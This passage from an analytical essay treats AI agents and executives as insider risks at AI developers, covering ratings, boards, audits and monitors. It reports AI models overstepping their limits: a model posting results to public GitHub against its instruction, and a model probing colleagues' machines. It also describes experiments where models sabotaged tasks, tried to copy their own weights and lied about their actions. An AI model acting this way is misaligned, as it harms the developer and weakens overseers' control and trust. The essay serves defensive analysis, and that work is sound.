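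Under the IAEA's definition, which includes vendors and contractors, "insider" can reasonably cover both the technician and the executive. But the IAEA calls people insiders so that an operator will plan against them, while version 2.2 used "sophisticated insider" for people against whom Anthropic did not promise protection. A reader can therefore agree that a cloud executive is an insider without agreeing that a developer may leave the executive out of its plans.

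The executive's ratings also vary by company. A cloud executive might rate (1, 3, 1) for copying weights if ordering the provider's staff to do it would be enough. If the machines released readable weights only with the developer's approval, authority would fall to 2, because the executive commands nobody at the developer. A developer should therefore record both how much authority a person has and whose staff that person can direct. The developer also cannot vet, dismiss or reassign another company's executives, so it must rely on technical protection and contracts.

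Anthropic's old policy required specified safeguards at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the newer policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public goals and "not hard commitments". Critics can still point out that the company missed a goal, but will find it harder to accuse it of breaking a promise. The change also shows that leaders who find a safeguard too demanding can openly rewrite the rule that requires it instead of secretly bypassing it.

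### Nobody above the executive

Access, authority and knowledge are a poor basis for classifying research scientists, because their knowledge may itself be what is stolen. The scheme has a different weakness with executives, because it assumes that the insider answers to a legitimate authority. A nuclear operator answers to the state, but a US AI developer has no licensing authority above it, so its chief executive is at the top of the chain of authority.

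Executives' authority affects the definitions of misuse and theft as well as the controls. If the chief executive decides which uses of an internal model the developer approves, nothing she does with the model counts as misuse. Similarly, a transfer of weights that would be theft if an engineer arranged it alone becomes a business decision if she orders it. A rating of 3 for authority does not show whether she may use that authority in a given way, so someone else has to decide that and be able to enforce the decision.

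### Boards, auditors and the White House accord

A company's board has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it may be unable to make the dismissal last if staff and the main investor oppose it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, stating that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then offered to hire Altman and any staff who left, and hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. He was back within days, as recounted in Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. The board might have held out longer if it had explained its decision more fully in public, which Murati says she pressed its members to do.

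Boards also depend on executives for information. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But the problem she describes could plausibly arise in any company where the board meets occasionally and executives prepare its papers.

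Outside auditors can examine logs, exceptions and staff appointments in detail, but they cannot overrule anyone. A chief executive who hires them and receives their report can choose lenient auditors or ignore what they find.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would connect the two. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the voluntary agreement, which provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

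1. Technical and operational controls that monitor models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

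The last layer is the most useful against an executive, because an auditor's findings could reach people with power over her without going through her. The accord is much weaker on enforcement. It doesn't prescribe a single testing method or create a common government-appointed auditor, so each company can choose who examines it.

On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company whose committee meets late.

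It also covers only part of the danger from executives. The controls concern what models can do and whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check those controls without asking who approved an exception for the weights or why a reviewer lost the job. Of the three cloud companies in the dispute over Anthropic's commitments, only Google is a signatory.

The ratings below apply the 0-to-3 scale to the checks themselves. Here, access means what the checker can inspect, authority means what it can stop, and knowledge means how well it understands the matter. The ratings are judgements, and the last row assumes a regulator like the one for US nuclear plants.

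| Check on a chief executive | Access | Authority | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board that relies on her reports | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Auditor that reports to her | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Board committee with its own auditor, as in the accord | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Licensing authority with inspectors | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The committee scores 2 for authority because dismissing a chief executive would normally require the whole board. Its scores for access and knowledge hold only if the auditor's work covers executives' orders and exceptions, which the accord does not require. A company could add this work to the auditor's contract without waiting for a law.

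A licensing authority would give executives the superior that the scheme assumes, since their company could not simply ignore or replace it. But it would also give a government more power over the most capable AI systems, and Forethought also lists heads of state among likely coup leaders. A licence would avoid much of that danger if it let officials stop a harmful transfer but did not let them use the models or order a transfer themselves.

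## AI agents working inside the developer

AI agents now do part of the work of a developer's scientists, engineers and administrators. An agent is software in which an AI model carries out a task step by step, running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. It may write training code, repair a fault on the cluster or search the developer's documents. For this it needs logins and information, and somebody has to give it the task. It therefore has something like the access, knowledge and authority of an insider, although the IAEA's definition of an insider covers only people.

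### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

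Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging* that Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other work records. The 26% is therefore the company's estimate of its own work, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents working without help succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

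### The case for treating agents as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that AI models can endanger an organisation in the same ways as its staff. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They write about US government agencies and contractors, but their reasoning would also apply to an AI developer:

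1. Insider risk, as US agencies define it, requires authorized access and an action that does damage, whether or not the insider meant any harm.
2. Agencies now give AI models authorized access to sensitive information, including on classified networks.
3. In experiments, models have disclosed information without permission, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. They also make mistakes.
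4. A model can therefore meet both conditions, even if it has no intentions in the human sense.

Pistillo and colleagues call the potential risk from AI agents "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. They add that it may be higher, because most official programmes define an insider as a person and may not cover models.

The argument shows that models could cause the same kinds of harm, but the risk also depends on how often the harm occurs. Pistillo and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in artificial tests does not show what a model will do in ordinary use. A case at OpenAI is more informative because it arose in the company's own research. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that an internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, posted them to public GitHub, where other people picked up its training method. After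 this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then later restored limited access with new safeguards.

Security specialists have also considered which of their methods would work on software. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, then replace "person" with "entity" to include AI. They describe human insiders as having legitimate access, an understanding of the organisation and its security, and authority over others. These attributes are close to the IAEA's list, though Martin and Mercer drew them from personnel security in general.

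The table sets out how their main ideas would apply to an agent. The last column is partly an interpretation.

| Idea from personnel security | Counterpart for an AI agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing "privilege creep", the build-up of old permissions | The same limits and audits | Good |
| Monitoring staff after hiring | Software that looks for unusual activity | Good |
| Vetting applicants | Tests of honesty and ability, and checks on where the model and its training data came from | Partial |
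| Judging whether someone means well | No clear counterpart | Poor |
| Holding someone accountable | No agreement on who would answer for the harm | Poor |
| Deterring a would-be insider | Deterring outsiders who might manipulate the agent | Poor |

Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many personnel security methods rest on limited evidence even for people. So even if a method is a good fit for agents, meaning that a developer could apply it to them, it may not work.

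Some rules already count models as insider threats. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", as Delaney and colleagues note. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. The SL5 draft calls AI systems a distinct form of insider threat.

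Delaney and colleagues cover misbehaving models separately from the confidential annex on staff, so that a company could publish a summary of the part on models. A developer could separate its reports in the same way and still rate staff and models on one scale.

### An agent that repairs a training run

Suppose a training run keeps stopping, and the engineer in charge asks an agent to find the cause and get it running again. During the task, the agent may read the run's code and logs, restart the run and change its settings. Software prevents the agent from reading the weight files, and a person must approve any connection outside the company. The ratings are judgements, as they were for staff.

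| Act | Access | Authority | Knowledge of the asset | Knowledge of the defences | Could it do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No, while the software restriction holds |
| Passing on algorithmic insights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | No, while a person must approve outside connections |
| Corrupting the run it is repairing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Misusing an internal model | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes, though monitoring might reveal it |

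In the last row, the agent would be misusing the model it runs on, for instance by doing work nobody had asked for.

The company grants access for each task, so these access ratings fall to 0 when the task ends. Rating access by work session suits a visiting contractor for the same reason, but it is easier to enforce for an agent because an agent has no badge and can't overhear conversations in the corridor. The limit is much weaker if an agent inherits all of its user's permissions. In another incident that OpenAI describes, a model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines under its owner's account without a good reason. The owner's permissions determined what the model could reach, although the task should have. The model also tried to enter colleagues' machines, but failed. OpenAI judged the incident to be of low severity.

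An agent's knowledge comes partly from training and partly from what it reads during the task. All copies of a model have the same training, so testing one copy's knowledge from training in effect tests all 30,000. But if the developer fine-tunes the model on its entire code base, every copy gains that knowledge, including those working for people who aren't allowed to see the code. This could undo years of compartmentalization. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that a model has already been fine-tuned on data from the US Department of War. The developer can at least remove the knowledge by returning to an older version of the model, which it can't do with a scientist who has learned a method.

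An agent can easily try again after failing, so OpenAI's success rates don't justify lower knowledge ratings. If it succeeds in 25% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the true figure is probably lower. Spoiling a run also takes less skill than repairing one, so the agent rates 3 for spoiling a run.

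The agent's authority is delegated, meaning a person lets it use some of their own power to act and decide. The engineer is allowed to choose the run's settings and has delegated that choice to the agent, so the agent rates 3 for corrupting this run. It would rate 0 for another team's run, because the engineer has no power over that run to delegate.

A short instruction can delegate more than the engineer realises. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. An engineer who asks an agent to "get the run going again" has not said whether it may delete old files to make room. An experienced colleague would probably ask before deleting them, but an agent might not.

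The engineer cannot watch every step, so other software does much of the supervision. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by agents on the platform before it takes effect, according to Raj. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions the company analysed, which works out to over 21,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors miss or how many harmless ones they block.

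### A junior engineer with and without an agent

An agent can also change what a member of staff could do. For example, an engineer who joined three months ago and prepares training data is allowed to read her own team's documents and propose changes to shared training code, which a colleague must approve. The table gives her ratings for access, authority and knowledge of the asset, first alone and then with each of two agents. One agent has exactly her permissions. The other is a shared agent that is allowed to read and repair any team's training runs, under the same restrictions on weights and outside connections as before.

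| Act | Alone | With an agent limited to her permissions | With the shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Passing on other teams' insights | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 3) |
| Corrupting a training run | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 3) |

Either agent increases her knowledge. Anthropic's study of coding sessions supports this, because people from every major occupation completed coding tasks with Claude. The study also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise, so a senior engineer would probably get more from the same agent. The ByteDance intern, who says a language model wrote his program, may have had similar help.

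Only the shared agent increases her access, because it is the only one with permissions she lacks. With it, she has a sufficient combination of access, authority and knowledge for two of the three acts. The company could prevent this by making the shared agent check each user's permissions before acting for them.

For corrupting a run, the pair's access and knowledge ratings are each the higher of the two partners' ratings. For passing on insights, this rule gives too low a rating. The engineer alone rates 1 for access and the agent alone rates 2, but together they rate 3. The agent cannot send other teams' methods outside the company, but it can read them and describe them to the engineer, who has no access to them herself but can talk to anyone after work. A developer that rated staff and agents separately would miss this danger.

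Her authority stays the same in every row, because an agent that works for her has no right to approve anything on her behalf. Her authority would grow if the company let agents approve code changes, because she could have one agent write a change and another approve it. Two-party authorization would then depend on her alone. Companies may be tempted to allow this to save time. If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people have a lot of it to review.

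A copy of the first agent makes a poor second reviewer, even if someone else runs it. Suppose a reviewer misses 1 harmful change in 20. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1 in 400, but two copies that miss the same changes would still miss 1 in 20. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's output. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and a developer would have to test whether they do.

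The ratings also leave out how much work a person can do. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, nearly ten times as much. Two engineers with the same position and permissions could therefore differ in output as much as an individual and a small team. A developer could record each person's agent budget next to their ratings.

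### Liability, copying and motive

One objection to treating an agent as an insider is that it has no career to lose and no court can punish it. This is a serious problem for personnel security, which relies partly on people's fear of being caught, but a smaller one for the ratings, which describe what someone could do and not what might restrain them. It matters most for approvals, because a person who signs off a harmful transfer risks dismissal or prosecution and so has a reason to look closely. Since an agent lacks that reason, a developer should reserve the most sensitive approvals for people and name an employee who answers for each agent.

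Unlike an employee, an agent is also something the company can copy, or switch off within seconds. The company need not worry about what the agent might tell a rival after leaving. But someone has to notice the problem in time. OpenAI quickly closed its model's post on GitHub, yet other people had already seen the training method and went on to use it.

A fault that is rare in one agent can occur daily when a company runs many copies. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 100,000, and 30,000 copies each complete ten tasks a day, the company should expect three incidents a day. Switching off every copy would stop the incidents, but a company whose agents lead a quarter of its research would hesitate to do so.

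The hardest objection concerns motive. An employee's loyalties usually change slowly, whereas new instructions can change an agent's behaviour immediately. Martin and Mercer warn that even well-meaning developers can spoil an agent's behaviour by repeatedly editing its instructions. The GitHub case can also be explained without a hostile motive. The public contest that the model was working on asked entrants to post their results on GitHub, and the model followed that instruction instead of its user's. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. In the IAEA's terms, such an agent is closer to an unwitting insider than to an adversary. That description is a poorer fit for the experiments, also cited by Pistillo and colleagues, in which models lied about their actions.

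A developer can test an agent thousands of times, far more often than it can vet an employee. But OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the behaviour that led it to pause access. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to become the most important kind as models grow more capable, because a very capable model might get around other limits, but they also say that motive is hard to measure. Until developers can measure motive better, its instability is a good reason to restrict what agents can access.

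### Access carries over best

Of the three attributes, access needs the least change to apply to AI agents. A computer system can check an agent's login as it would a person's, and the company can restrict an agent to one task more strictly than it could an employee. An audit of indirect access can include both agents and staff. Access ratings also don't depend on whether the agent has a motive or fears punishment.

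A developer can rate each staff member's knowledge individually, but most of an agent's knowledge comes from the version of the model it runs on. The developer would therefore rate each version once, review the rating after any fine-tuning, and keep a record of what each task allowed the agent to read. It would also have to treat any notes that an agent saves as sensitive documents, because a later agent could read them.

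Of the three measures, authority applies least well to agents, because an agent has none until a person delegates it. A numerical rating alone would be misleading, so the record should also name that person and state the limits of the task. This is harder if agents can start other agents. If one agent starts ten, and each of those starts ten more, 111 agents are acting on a single instruction. The company would have to attach the person's name and the original limits to every agent's record.
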